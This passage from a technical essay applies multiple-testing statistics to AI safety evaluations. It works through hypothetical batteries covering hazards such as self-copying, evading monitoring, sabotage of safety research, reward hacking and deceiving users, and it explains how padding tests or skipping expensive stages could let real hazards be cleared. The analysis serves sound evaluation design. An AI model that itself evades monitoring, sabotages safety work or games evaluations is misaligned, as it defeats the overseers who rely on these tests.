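Comparing these bounds with the threshold rates gives the same verdicts as Bonferroni, so the bounds do not support the extra clearances from Holm's procedure. The p-value for chemical weapons is 0.0061, above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0050, so the upper bound for that hazard is above its threshold even though Holm's procedure clears it. The developer has to choose between Holm's longer list of cleared hazards and Bonferroni's more informative bounds, because the 5% limit does not cover both together.

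Šidák's version gives slightly narrower bounds. Each has an error allowance of 1 - 0.95^(1/m), which is exact if the tests are independent. The FDA describes a similar scheme for p-values and warns that it can exceed the error limit when endpoints are negatively correlated. With ten hazards, the allowance rises only from 0.500% to 0.512%, which is too little to clear a third hazard in the example.

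Arawjo recommends Šidák's version for intervals around the differences between models on fewer than 100 items. For every type of data and sample size, its intervals all contained the true differences at least 95% of the time on average, and in the worst single scenario they did so 89.7% of the time. Intervals from a bootstrap method that uses the largest statistic all contained the true differences only 3.3% of the time in their worst pass/fail scenario.

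### The dispute over adjustment

Some researchers reject routine corrections. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, objects that reducing false positives among null associations produces more false negatives among real ones. He also rejects the theory behind routine adjustment, the "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever the data show. In his view, this hypothesis undermines empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws.

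The first objection is strong when a developer is looking for danger. In the simulated upgrades described earlier, a correction made the one real alarm harder to raise. The objection is weaker when the developer is trying to rule out severe hazards, because a false negative is then usually the less harmful error.

Frane answers the second objection by pointing out that Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. A developer can therefore use it without believing that all ten hazards are present.

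Rubin (2024) makes a more precise criticism in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, arguing that the need for adjustment depends on the claim. In one example, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. Claiming a difference in at least one subject requires a correction, because any of the three tests could produce that claim by mistake. Claiming a difference in biology from the biology test alone requires no correction, because that claim has the same 5% error rate whether the researcher runs three tests or millions. Rubin accepts that the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests, but considers it irrelevant to any particular claim. Researchers who lower alpha and then make only separate claims lose power for nothing. Rubin takes the same position in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*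 (2026) and extends it to decisions that a researcher makes but never reports.

Rubin also argues that a corrected test of "at least one" does not identify which one. Frane responds to a similar complaint, which compares adjustment to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and tells the patient only that some are abnormal. Frane replies that this describes a single overall test, whereas Bonferroni supports a statement about each hypothesis. The closed-testing proof supports this reply because it limits the chance of an error anywhere in the list of individual clearances.

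Whether a table of hazards needs a correction depends on how people read it. Rubin's argument applies to the electricity company if it decided in advance to look only at critical infrastructure. Its chance of relying on a false clearance is then at most 5%, however many rows the table has. The argument does not apply to a customer who searches the table for any use that looks safe. With forty hazards, that customer could face the 87% chance of a false clearance calculated earlier. A regulator responsible for every row is in a similar position. Unreported tests are a further problem, because a developer who published only its successes would already have selected the results that look safe.

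Economists have also tried to settle the question by starting from the decisions to be made. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, consider a drug tested in both women and men. Approving it for women requires evidence of a benefit in women. A benefit in men is neither necessary nor sufficient, so neither the all-pass rule nor the any-success rule fits this decision. They also point out that a drug regulator is almost certain to make at least one error across all its decisions. If it tried to hold that probability to 5%, it would almost never approve a new treatment.

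That leaves the question of which tests belong together. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, answer it with research costs. Their regulator wants to discourage companies from testing treatments they know to be harmful in the hope of a lucky result. Let C be the cost of a study with m tests and b the company's gain from each approval. If every treatment is at best useless, the company expects to gain at most m × alpha × b from false approvals, where alpha applies to each test. The regulator keeps this from exceeding C by setting

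alpha = C / (m × b)

If a study costs the same regardless of the number of tests, alpha is divided by m, as under Bonferroni. If the cost grows in proportion to m, it offsets the increase in tests and no correction is necessary. Real studies fall in between. Using published costs of drug trials, Viviano and colleagues calculate that an alpha of 5% for one test should become 3.2% with two tests and 2.6% with three, and should approach 1.4% as the number grows. In economic field experiments, where extra treatments add relatively little to the cost, the result is close to the standard correction.

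For AI developers, this reasoning would favour a substantial correction for automated tests, because adding another set of prompts costs little once the testing system exists. It would favour a smaller correction for trials with people, such as the eight-week biology experiment, if each additional hazard needed its own participants.

But the formula also depends on the gain from passing. If a $1 million test could earn the developer $100 million, alpha would be 1% even for a single test. The model lets the benefits of good approvals offset the harm of bad ones, which is hard to accept for biological weapons. It is more useful for deciding how much to correct for multiple tests across a long list of moderate hazards than for setting alpha for the worst ones.

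A developer can serve both sides of this dispute by publishing the uncorrected p-value for every test it ran next to the corrected verdicts. The electricity company can then use the p-value of 0.044 for critical infrastructure, and the regulator can see that the same result is not significant under any of the three corrections.

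## Screening many behaviours with false discovery rate control

The Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg methods limit the chance of even one wrong rejection. This standard is strict for a developer who screens hundreds of behaviours for signs of trouble and plans to check every alarm anyway. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the expected share of rejections that are wrong.

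### The procedure and its guarantee

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts from a target false discovery rate, q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2 × q/m, and so on, up to the largest, which faces the full q.
3. Find the largest p-value that is within its limit. Reject its null hypothesis and those of all smaller p-values.

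The table applies it to the ten-hazard battery with q at 5%. The last two columns show the Benjamini-Yekutieli version, described below.

| Hazard | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Verdict | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself to outside computers | 0.0004 | 0.005 | cleared | 0.0017 | cleared |
| Help with biological weapons | 0.0019 | 0.010 | cleared | 0.0034 | cleared |
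| Writing working exploits | 0.0052 | 0.015 | cleared | 0.0051 | cleared |
| Help with chemical weapons | 0.0061 | 0.020 | cleared | 0.0068 | cleared |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 0.0090 | 0.025 | cleared | 0.0085 | cleared |
| Deceiving users | 0.0099 | 0.030 | cleared | 0.0102 | cleared |
| Sabotage of safety research | 0.021 | 0.035 | cleared | 0.0120 | no |
| Reward hacking | 0.028 | 0.040 | cleared | 0.0137 | no |
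| Attacks on critical infrastructure | 0.044 | 0.045 | cleared | 0.0154 | no |
| Evading monitoring | 0.062 | 0.050 | no | 0.0171 | no |

Benjamini-Hochberg clears nine hazards, compared with four for Holm and six for Hochberg. Its limits come from an estimate of the share of cleared hazards that are false clearances, and it selects the longest list for which this estimate is no more than q. If the developer clears every hazard with a p-value up to 0.044, the expected number of false clearances is at most 10 × 0.044, or 0.44. Nine hazards meet this cutoff, so the estimated share is 0.44/9, or 4.9%. Moving the cutoff to 0.062 would add a tenth hazard and raise the estimate to 0.62/10, or 6.2%.

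Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, the false discovery rate is at most q × m0/m, where m0 is the number of true null hypotheses. Since m0 is unknown, the developer can only guarantee that the rate is at most q.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. The condition is that a higher statistic on a test whose null hypothesis is true never makes high values on the other tests less likely. Normally distributed statistics from one-sided tests meet this condition if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other. Tests that share data often have to rely on it. For example, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the procedure to pick out documents that a model may have trained on, and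 the p-values are dependent because they are all computed using the same calibration documents.

For any other dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. The divisor is 2.93 for ten tests, 4.28 for forty and 6.79 for 500. In the example, this reduces the number of cleared hazards from nine to six. The correction guards against a worst-case joint distribution that Benjamini and Yekutieli describe as bizarre and rarely encountered. In *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*, Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025) note the correction's reputation for low power and derive a version that never rejects less and often rejects more.

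### Why it suits triage

Triage means deciding which behaviours deserve a closer look. The null hypothesis is that a behaviour is safe, so a wrong rejection only leads to some follow-up work. Benjamini and Hochberg had this use in mind when they described screening chemicals for new drugs, where too many false leads would burden the second phase of testing.

Suppose a developer checks 500 behaviours for an increase since the last model. The true rate has risen by three standard errors in 40 of them and has not changed in the other 460. With independent one-sided tests, the average results are roughly as follows.

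| Rule | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, alpha 5% | 36 | 23 | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 30% | 35 | 13 | 5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 10% | 28 | 3 | 12 |
| Bonferroni, overall alpha 10% | 12 | 0.1 | 28 |

Bonferroni leads to about three fewer wasted investigations than Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, but misses 16 more real problems. A developer with enough staff to investigate 48 alarms should probably set q at 30%, because a missed problem usually matters more than a wasted day. For the few behaviours that would be catastrophic, it makes sense to skip the correction and follow up every result with a p-value below 5%.

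People who monitor the safety of medicines work in much the same way. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* covers five methods for flagging side effects that control the false discovery rate and only one that controls the family-wise error rate. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases* describes a similar search for links between medicines taken in pregnancy and birth defects. False discovery rate methods produce a list of signals, and experts then rank them using the literature, biological plausibility and further analysis.

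### Two audits of AI models

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) screened for changes that developers had not intended. For each group of related prompts, one AI model reads responses from before and after a modification and proposes a difference in behaviour. A second model scores new responses by how well they fit the proposed description, and is not told which version wrote them. If the scores separate the two versions, the difference gets a small p-value. The team applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to each set of prompts, with the false discovery rate set at 5%.

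The proposed differences came from 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. An average of 108 passed for a model retrained on another model's reasoning, and 41 passed for a model in which the team had edited ten facts. Some edits were about places such as Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception, which a developer would want to investigate. Each proposed difference cost about $0.09, so a few false leads are inexpensive.

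The method found no validated differences for a third model, trained to forget Harry Potter, on the same 135 groups. It found an average of ten on 50 groups of prompts that asked the model to complete factual text. The first result therefore depended on the choice of prompts, and Pope and colleagues warn that their method may also miss rare or adversarial failures.

Automated audits can be very unreliable without statistical control. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for patterns in the output of text and image models, such as longer recipes in French than in English or a bias towards right-handed people. They then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For agents that relied on their own judgment, the estimated false discovery rate was between 40% and nearly 100%, depending on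 the search method.

The team at Google DeepMind then spent half of each agent's queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them. They converted each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The e-value form of Benjamini-Hochberg reports the k patterns with the largest e-values, for the largest k at which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(k × q). Here K is the maximum number of patterns, fixed in advance, and q is the target false discovery rate. This procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. It lowered the rate to around the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries.

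Part of that loss comes from having to guess K. A new method, DISCO, avoids the guess by using the number of patterns actually tested, but it restricts what the agent can see of earlier results when choosing the next pattern. It found more true patterns than the comparable methods at the same 10% target. The simpler approach still exceeded the target false discovery rate on some tasks, possibly because agents proposed patterns too vague to test properly. The patterns in these experiments were mostly harmless, so error rates could be quite different in a search for deception or sabotage.

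A method that reports more discoveries can also get a smaller share of them right. In bias audits with planted effects, *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found that Benjamini-Hochberg detected more of the planted effects than Bonferroni, but with much lower precision. Holm gave almost the same results as Bonferroni.

### Why it is weak for clearance

The null hypothesis in each test is that the system is dangerous, so each wrong rejection is a false clearance. Suppose a battery covers 40 hazards, of which ten are exactly at their threshold rates and 30 are plainly absent. For independent tests with q set at 5%, the false discovery rate is 5% × 10/40, or 1.25%.

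The 30 absent hazards have p-values near zero and take the first 30 places in the list. The smallest of the other ten p-values therefore faces a limit of 31/40 × 5%, or 3.9%. The chance that at least one real hazard gets through is

1 - (1 - 0.03875)^10 = 33%

So a third of such batteries would clear a hazard that is present. The average share of false clearances stays low because one error among 31 clearances is only 3%, and the other two-thirds of batteries contain no error. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* points out that a bound on the average does not stop the actual proportion from varying. Under Holm's procedure, about 5% of such batteries would contain a false clearance.

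The 30 easy tests account for most of the risk of a false clearance. If the developer had tested only the ten real hazards, Benjamini-Hochberg would have cleared at least one of them 5% of the time. Adding 30 tests that the model passes easily raises that chance to 33%, even though it lowers the false discovery rate from 5% to 1.25%. By padding the battery with trivial tests, a developer could therefore make real hazards easier to clear while improving the published error rate. With 400 hazards in the same proportions, the chance of at least one false clearance is 98%.

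Selective reading makes this worse. If the ten real hazards are the severe ones, a regulator who looks only at severe hazards will see only wrong clearances. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, warn that the false discovery rate among a chosen subset of the rejected hypotheses can exceed its target. They consider false discovery rate methods poorly suited to confirmatory research, where no later experiment will remove the errors.

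Their alternative lets the reader choose any set of hypotheses and uses closed testing to put an upper bound on the number of wrong rejections in it. For the nine hazards that Benjamini-Hochberg clears in the example, closed testing with Simes's method gives 95% confidence that at most three are false clearances, provided the tests are independent. With Bonferroni tests, which don't require independence, the bound is five. A regulator would probably find "up to three of these nine" more worrying than an average error rate of 5%.

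The false discovery rate is arguably suitable even for final decisions. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* argues that it may suit trials of several treatments because it adapts to the share of treatments that work. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that a new treatment can be better overall even if a few of its apparent benefits are false. Both arguments depend on good results making up for errors. That could hold for a long list of mild, similar hazards, where the harm grows roughly with the number of mistakes. It does not hold for biological weapons, because safety on other hazards does not make up for that danger.

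### Weighting errors by severity

The ordinary false discovery rate counts a false clearance for biological weapons the same as one for reward hacking. The weighted version gives each hypothesis a weight and controls the expected value of

total weight of wrong rejections / total weight of all rejections

*Weighted false discovery rate controlling procedures for clinical trials* (Benjamini and Cohen, 2016) describes the matching procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values as before, but the limit for each one is q times the fraction of the total weight accumulated so far. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for the positive dependence described above.

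This can do the opposite of what a safety team wants. In the ten-hazard example, suppose the three most severe hazards each have a weight of 10 and the others each have a weight of 1, for a total of 37. The limit for biological weapons rises from 1.0% to 1.5% (11/37 × 5%), and the limit for critical infrastructure rises from 4.5% to 4.9%. The severe hazards become easier to clear because their own weight counts towards their limits. That makes sense in a drug trial, where researchers give more weight to the endpoints they especially want to establish.

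Basu, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing*, use separate weights for the cost of a wrong rejection and the value of a correct one. Their ideal procedure needs the probability that each null hypothesis is true given the data. It maximises the expected value of correct rejections, subject to

sum of cost weight × (probability of error - alpha) ≤ 0

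over the rejected hypotheses, on average. A high cost weight now makes a doubtful hazard harder to clear, as it should. But the procedure always clears a hazard whose probability of being present is below alpha, however severe it is, and doing so creates room for other errors. With alpha at 5%, clearing a hazard with a cost weight of 100 and a 4% chance of being present contributes -1 to the sum. That is enough to clear two hazards with a weight of 1 that are each 55% likely to be present.

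Setting a separate alpha for each hazard, as under the all-pass rule, avoids this kind of trade. Weighted rates seem more useful in triage, where the weights can direct follow-up work towards the alarms that would matter most if real.

### When the procedure matches the all-pass rule

Benjamini-Hochberg is safe for one kind of clearance decision, where the developer sets q equal to alpha and releases the model only if the procedure clears every hazard.

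1. If the largest p-value is at most alpha, it is within its limit, which is m × alpha/m, or alpha. The procedure then rejects that null hypothesis and all the others.
2. If the procedure clears every hazard, the largest p-value must be within its own limit, because no later p-value could have brought it onto the list. It is therefore at most alpha.

The procedure thus clears every hazard exactly when every test rejects at level alpha, which is the all-pass rule. By the three-step proof given earlier, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is at most alpha however the tests depend on one another, even where the false discovery rate guarantee would fail. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is unnecessary for this decision and would make it much stricter by requiring every p-value to be at most 1.7% with ten hazards or 1.2% with forty.

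In the example, both rules block release. A developer who released the model anyway because nine of the ten tests cleared it would lose the all-pass guarantee. The developer would also lose it by dropping the monitoring test after seeing its result, even though the remaining nine tests would then appear to satisfy the rule.

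## Testing in order of severity or cost

Holm's procedure and Benjamini-Hochberg both sort the hazards by p-value, so the results determine the order. A developer who instead fixes the order before testing can test every hazard at the full alpha and still publish a partial list of clearances.

### The fixed-sequence method

The developer ranks the hazards in advance, tests each one in that order at the full alpha, and stops at the first failure. That hazard and all later ones stay uncleared. The table shows results for the ten-hazard battery in order of severity, with alpha at 5%. The last two columns show the fallback method, described below.

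| Severity rank and hazard | p-value | Fixed sequence (limit 0.050) | Fallback limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Help with biological weapons | 0.0019 | cleared | 0.005 | cleared |
| 2. Help with chemical weapons | 0.0061 | cleared | 0.010 | cleared |
| 3. Attacks on critical infrastructure | 0.044 | cleared | 0.015 | no |
| 4. Copying itself to outside computers | 0.0004 | cleared | 0.005 | cleared |
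| 5. Sabotage of safety research | 0.021 | cleared | 0.010 | no |
| 6. Evading monitoring | 0.062 | no, stop | 0.005 | no |
| 7. Writing working exploits | 0.0052 | no | 0.005 | no |
| 8. Deceiving users | 0.0099 | no | 0.005 | no |
| 9. Reward hacking | 0.028 | no | 0.005 | no |
| 10. Obeying hidden instructions | 0.0090 | no | 0.005 | no |

The fixed sequence clears the first five hazards. The last four in the sequence would stay uncleared even if each had a p-value of one in a million. On the same data, Holm's procedure clears working exploits, but not critical infrastructure or sabotage.

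The chance of any false clearance is at most alpha:

1. If any hazards are present, one of them comes first in the order.
2. The developer can clear a later hazard only after clearing that one.
3. Any false clearance therefore requires a wrong rejection in the test for that one hazard, which has a probability of at most alpha.

The argument holds under any dependence between the tests, but only if the order does not depend on the data. If the developer sorted the hazards by p-value after seeing the results and then applied the 5% limit to each, the method would clear every hazard with a p-value up to 0.05, the same as testing without any correction.

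Zhang and colleagues use the same proof to show that a developer with several candidate models need not divide alpha among them. The developer can instead fix an order, test each candidate at the full alpha, stop at the first failure and release any candidate that passed before it.

*Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) defines an adjusted p-value as the smallest alpha at which a procedure would reject a given hypothesis. In a fixed sequence, this is the largest p-value among that hypothesis and those tested before it. Self-copying therefore has an adjusted p-value of 0.044, although its own p-value is 0.0004, and the last five hazards all have 0.062. The last hazard's adjusted p-value is also the p-value for the all-pass rule, so the fixed sequence clears all ten hazards exactly when the all-pass rule would release the model. When some tests fail, the fixed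 sequence can still give a partial list of cleared hazards without raising the error limit, which the all-pass rule with Holm's procedure as a backup cannot do.

The drawback is that tests late in the list have less power. If all ten hazards are absent and each independent test has 90% power, the method clears 5.9 hazards on average, and it clears the tenth only 35% of the time. The FDA describes a trial with a p-value of 0.59 on its first endpoint and 0.001 on its second. The second result does not count because the first failed, although Bonferroni would have accepted it. A company that ignored the first result would bring back the multiplicity problem.

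Ranking by severity also gives biological weapons a limit of 5%, ten times Bonferroni's, although the most severe hazards should have the strictest limits. A developer can keep the order but tighten the early limits, because the proof still holds if each hazard has its own limit and none exceeds the overall 5%. With a limit of 1% for the three most severe hazards, the sequence in the example would stop at critical infrastructure, having cleared only two hazards.

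### Keeping some alpha in reserve

The fallback method allows testing to continue after a failure. The developer divides alpha among the hazards and tests them in order. When a hazard is cleared, the developer adds all the alpha used to test it to the next hazard's share. After a failure, the next hazard has only its own share.

With equal shares of 0.5%, the fallback method clears three hazards in the example. It no longer clears critical infrastructure or sabotage, and it does not clear working exploits, whose p-value of 0.0052 is just above the limit of 0.0050. With 3% for the first hazard, 1% for the fourth, 1% for the seventh and nothing for the rest, the method would clear five, including working exploits and deceiving users. That split is easy to recommend after seeing the p-values, so the developer has to choose the shares before seeing them.

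In the FDA's example, a company that had reserved 1% of its 5% alpha for the second endpoint could have claimed that benefit.

### Serial and parallel gates

Gatekeeping can also apply to groups of hypotheses, which statisticians call families. Under serial gatekeeping, the developer must reject every null hypothesis in the first family before testing the second. The developer can use the all-pass rule for the first family, running each test at the full alpha, and then test the second family at the full alpha with any method that controls the error rate within it.

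Suppose the three most severe hazards form the first family. Their p-values are all below 5%, so the gate to the second family opens. Holm's procedure then clears four of the other seven hazards: self-copying, working exploits, hidden instructions and deceiving users. The total of seven clearances is more than the fixed sequence, Holm or Hochberg achieves alone, and the error limit holds however the tests depend on one another. If any of the first three hazards is present, the gate opens wrongly with probability at most 5%. If none is, only the second family can produce a false clearance, and Holm's procedure limits that probability to 5%.

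The critical infrastructure test passed with a p-value of 0.044. If the p-value had been 0.051, testing would have stopped there, and the developer could not have cleared the system on any test, including the one for biological weapons.

Parallel gatekeeping allows testing of the second family once at least one test in the first succeeds. The first family needs a method, such as Bonferroni, that leaves some alpha for the second. Ordinary Holm is unsuitable because it reuses the alpha from each success within the first family. In the example, each of the three severe hazards is tested at 1.67%. The system passes the tests for biological and chemical weapons but fails the one for critical infrastructure, so two-thirds of alpha, or 3.33%, moves to the second family. Holm's procedure at that level clears self-copying and working exploits, for four clearances in all. Parallel gatekeeping suits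 a published table of separate verdicts, but it would be a poor basis for release because testing could move on to the second family with a severe hazard still in doubt.

Some hypotheses have a natural order. The FDA lets a company with a single endpoint test first whether its drug is non-inferior to an existing one and then whether it is better, both at the full alpha. A developer can do the same by testing one harm rate against increasingly strict thresholds. If 299 independent trials produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound is just under 1%, and the developer can claim that the rate is below 5%, 2% and 1% without correcting for multiple tests.

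A second endpoint complicates the testing order. After showing non-inferiority on one endpoint, a company may want to test both superiority on that endpoint and non-inferiority on another. Either claim could be wrong by itself, so the company has to split alpha between the two tests or run them in a fixed order. An AI developer would face the same choice if, after showing that a new model is no worse than the old one on harmful compliance, it wanted to claim that the new model is better on harmful compliance and no worse on prompt injection.

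### Passing alpha along arrows

In 2009, Bretz and three co-authors published a graphical method that covers all these procedures. Burman and colleagues derived it independently, according to *Adjusted inference for multiple testing procedure in group sequential designs* (2023). Each hypothesis is a point on a graph and starts with a share of alpha, which may be zero. The shares add up to the overall alpha. Arrows between the points have weights from 0 to 1, and the weights on the arrows leaving any point add up to at most 1. When the developer clears a hazard, that hazard's alpha moves along the arrows leaving its point, in proportion to their weights.

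Let r be the hazard just cleared, and let g_jk be the weight of the arrow from hazard j to hazard k. For the remaining hazards, the updates are

new alpha_j = alpha_j + alpha_r × g_rj

new g_jk = (g_jk + g_jr × g_rk) / (1 - g_jr × g_rj)

The second formula reconnects the graph after removing r. An arrow that led to r now continues along r's own arrows, and the division removes any loop back to the arrow's starting point.

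Take four hazards from the example: biological weapons, critical infrastructure, working exploits and deceiving users. The two severe hazards start with 2.5% each and the other two with nothing. The arrows are:

- from biological weapons, 0.5 to critical infrastructure and 0.5 to working exploits
- from critical infrastructure, 0.5 to biological weapons and 0.5 to deceiving users
- from working exploits, 1 to critical infrastructure
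- from deceiving users, 1 to biological weapons

| Step | Biological weapons (p = 0.0019) | Critical infrastructure (p = 0.044) | Working exploits (p = 0.0052) | Deceiving users (p = 0.0099) | Cleared at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | Biological weapons |
| 2 | – | 3.75% | 1.25% | 0 | Working exploits |
| 3 | – | 5% | – | 0 | Critical infrastructure |
| 4 | – | – | – | 5% | Deceiving users |

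Clearing biological weapons moves 1.25% to each of critical infrastructure and working exploits. The graph also gains an arrow from critical infrastructure to working exploits, with a weight of (0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 - 0.5 × 0.5), or one-third. The weight of the existing arrow from critical infrastructure to deceiving users rises to 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. The arrow from deceiving users to biological weapons is replaced by two arrows from deceiving users, one to critical infrastructure and one to working exploits, each with a weight of 0.5.

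At step 2, the p-value for the critical infrastructure test is 0.044, still above its threshold of 0.0375. The working exploits test passes, so its alpha of 0.0125 moves to the critical infrastructure test, which then passes at 0.05, and the full 0.05 moves to the test for deceiving users.

Holm's procedure would also clear these four hazards, but the two methods differ when the results are weaker. If the p-values were 0.02 and 0.03 for the severe hazards and above 0.1 for the other two, the graph would clear both severe hazards and Holm's procedure would clear none. If instead the p-value for working exploits were 0.02 and the others were unchanged, Holm's procedure would still clear all four, but the graph would clear only biological weapons. The graph makes clearance easier for the hazards that receive alpha at the start and harder for the rest.

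*Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Test Procedures* (2024) notes that the order in which the developer clears hazards does not affect the final list. The family-wise error rate also stays within the overall alpha. In the paper's example, three hypotheses about a drug's efficacy share alpha equally and three safety hypotheses start with none, so a safety claim can be made only after an efficacy claim. Like Holm's procedure, the method is a shortcut for closed testing, but it uses weighted Bonferroni tests.

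*graphMTP* (2026) describes software for such graphs and lists Holm, fixed-sequence, fallback and gatekeeping procedures as special cases. Holm's graph starts with an equal share of alpha on each hazard and has arrows of equal weight between all the hazards. The fixed-sequence graph starts with all of alpha on the first hazard and has an arrow of weight 1 from each hazard to the next.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

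AI developers often order their tests by cost. They start with automated tests, then move to expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and then to uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's performance. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* calls the automated tests "Scalable Evaluations" and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. Its "Deep Dives" include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies.

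If clearance requires a good result at every stage, the all-pass proof applies to the stages for a single hazard. Each stage can use the full alpha, provided it really tests that hazard with a known chance of error. After any bad result the model can no longer pass, so the developer can stop and save the cost of the remaining stages.

Suppose automated tests cost $10,000 and fail 20% of models, red-teaming costs $200,000 and fails 10%, and an uplift trial costs $2 million and fails 15%. If the failures are independent, running the stages in that order costs about $1.61 million per model on average, compared with about $2.18 million in reverse order. In general, the cheapest order starts with the stage that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure, so a moderately expensive test that fails many models may belong early in the sequence.

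### Skipping the expensive test after a good result

A skip-if-reassuring screen clears a model for a hazard when a cheap test finds little sign of danger, and only the remaining models take the expensive test. Any dangerous model that the cheap test misses is then cleared without further testing.

Suppose the screen flags 90% of dangerous models and the expensive test catches 95% of those it examines. If their errors are independent, the two stages together catch

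0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

This is worse than either test alone, because the expensive test can overturn the screen's correct alarms but is never run on the models that the screen missed. The table compares the possible rules.

| Rule for clearing the hazard | Dangerous models cleared, independent errors | Range under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 10% | 10% |
| Expensive test alone | 5% | 5% |
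| Skip the expensive test if the screen is reassuring | 14.5% | 10% to 15% |
| Require a good result on both | 0.5% | 0% to 5% |

The screen gives the model a second way to be cleared, so this is an any-success rule and needs a correction. To keep the chance of a false clearance at or below 5%, the two miss rates must add up to no more than 5%, for example 3% for the screen and 2% for the expensive test. A developer who reports only the expensive test's 5% miss rate omits the larger part of the risk.

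Screening can save enough money to justify the extra false clearances. For example, an evaluator might screen 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, with a test that costs $10,000 per model and wrongly flags 20% of safe models. If the full test costs $2 million per model, screening cuts the annual cost from $40 million to about $11 million and adds 0.19 false clearances a year, or roughly one every five years. A more sensitive screen that flags 99% of dangerous models and half of safe ones would bring the annual cost to about $22 million and add only one false clearance about every 50 years. For severe hazards, it is probably better to use a sensitive screen, even if it flags many safe models.

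A screen's miss rate is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a screen catches at least 90% of dangerous models, a developer would need to test it on 29 independent examples of such models and have it flag every one. Showing that it catches at least 95% would take 59 examples. Nobody has that many for the worst hazards, and models derived from one another are not independent examples.

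OpenAI's framework permits this kind of skip. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model, and if no result crosses its threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend "no further action". The group can also ask for a Deep Dive or overrule the scores based on other evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, keeps the same general order but treats any one-time measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, which would make a low score weak grounds for skipping the next stage.

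### How the stages work in practice

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed the biological risks of Claude Mythos Preview with automated tests, expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. In July, it ran only automated tests for biological and chemical risks on Claude Opus 5, because it judged that the model did not exceed the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, an existing model.

Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tests may not capture the risk from general improvements in research ability.

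Its case that Opus 5 was weaker drew on other evidence, including a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after dropping the selectivity goal, and the other produced nothing.

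This count is very weak evidence. If both models had the same chance of delivering all 30 designs and only one of the three runs succeeded, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. How the other two runs failed is more informative, since both got stuck in repeated checking. Anthropic also kept the protections it had applied to the previous Opus model. Still, the decision to skip the human tests depended on a comparison between models that the automated scores did not support. In September, Anthropic again argued partly by comparison, noting that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that had counted against that model's ability to help develop novel weapons.

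A cheap test can also stop being useful for ruling out a danger once models can pass it. Anthropic once used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research, because a model that failed them probably lacked that ability. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two, and the company no longer relies on the set. METR (2026) similarly ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks did not provide one, so METR based its judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

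A developer who starts from the null hypothesis of danger should treat an inconclusive result as a failure to clear the hazard. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its own tests and expert assessments could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### Choosing the order

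A developer does not have to run the tests in the same order as its claims. It can run the cheap tests first and still rank the claims by severity, as long as it fixes that ranking beforehand and counts each claim's result only after every higher-ranked claim has succeeded.

The FDA mentions clinical relevance and likelihood of success as criteria for ranking tests, but the two can conflict. Suppose ten hazards are all absent, nine tests have 95% power and one has 50%, and the results are independent. A fixed sequence clears 4.0 hazards on average if the weak test comes first and 7.3 if it comes last. But if the weak test covers the most severe hazard, moving it to the end would undermine the reason for ranking by severity, and it is better to give that test more trials.

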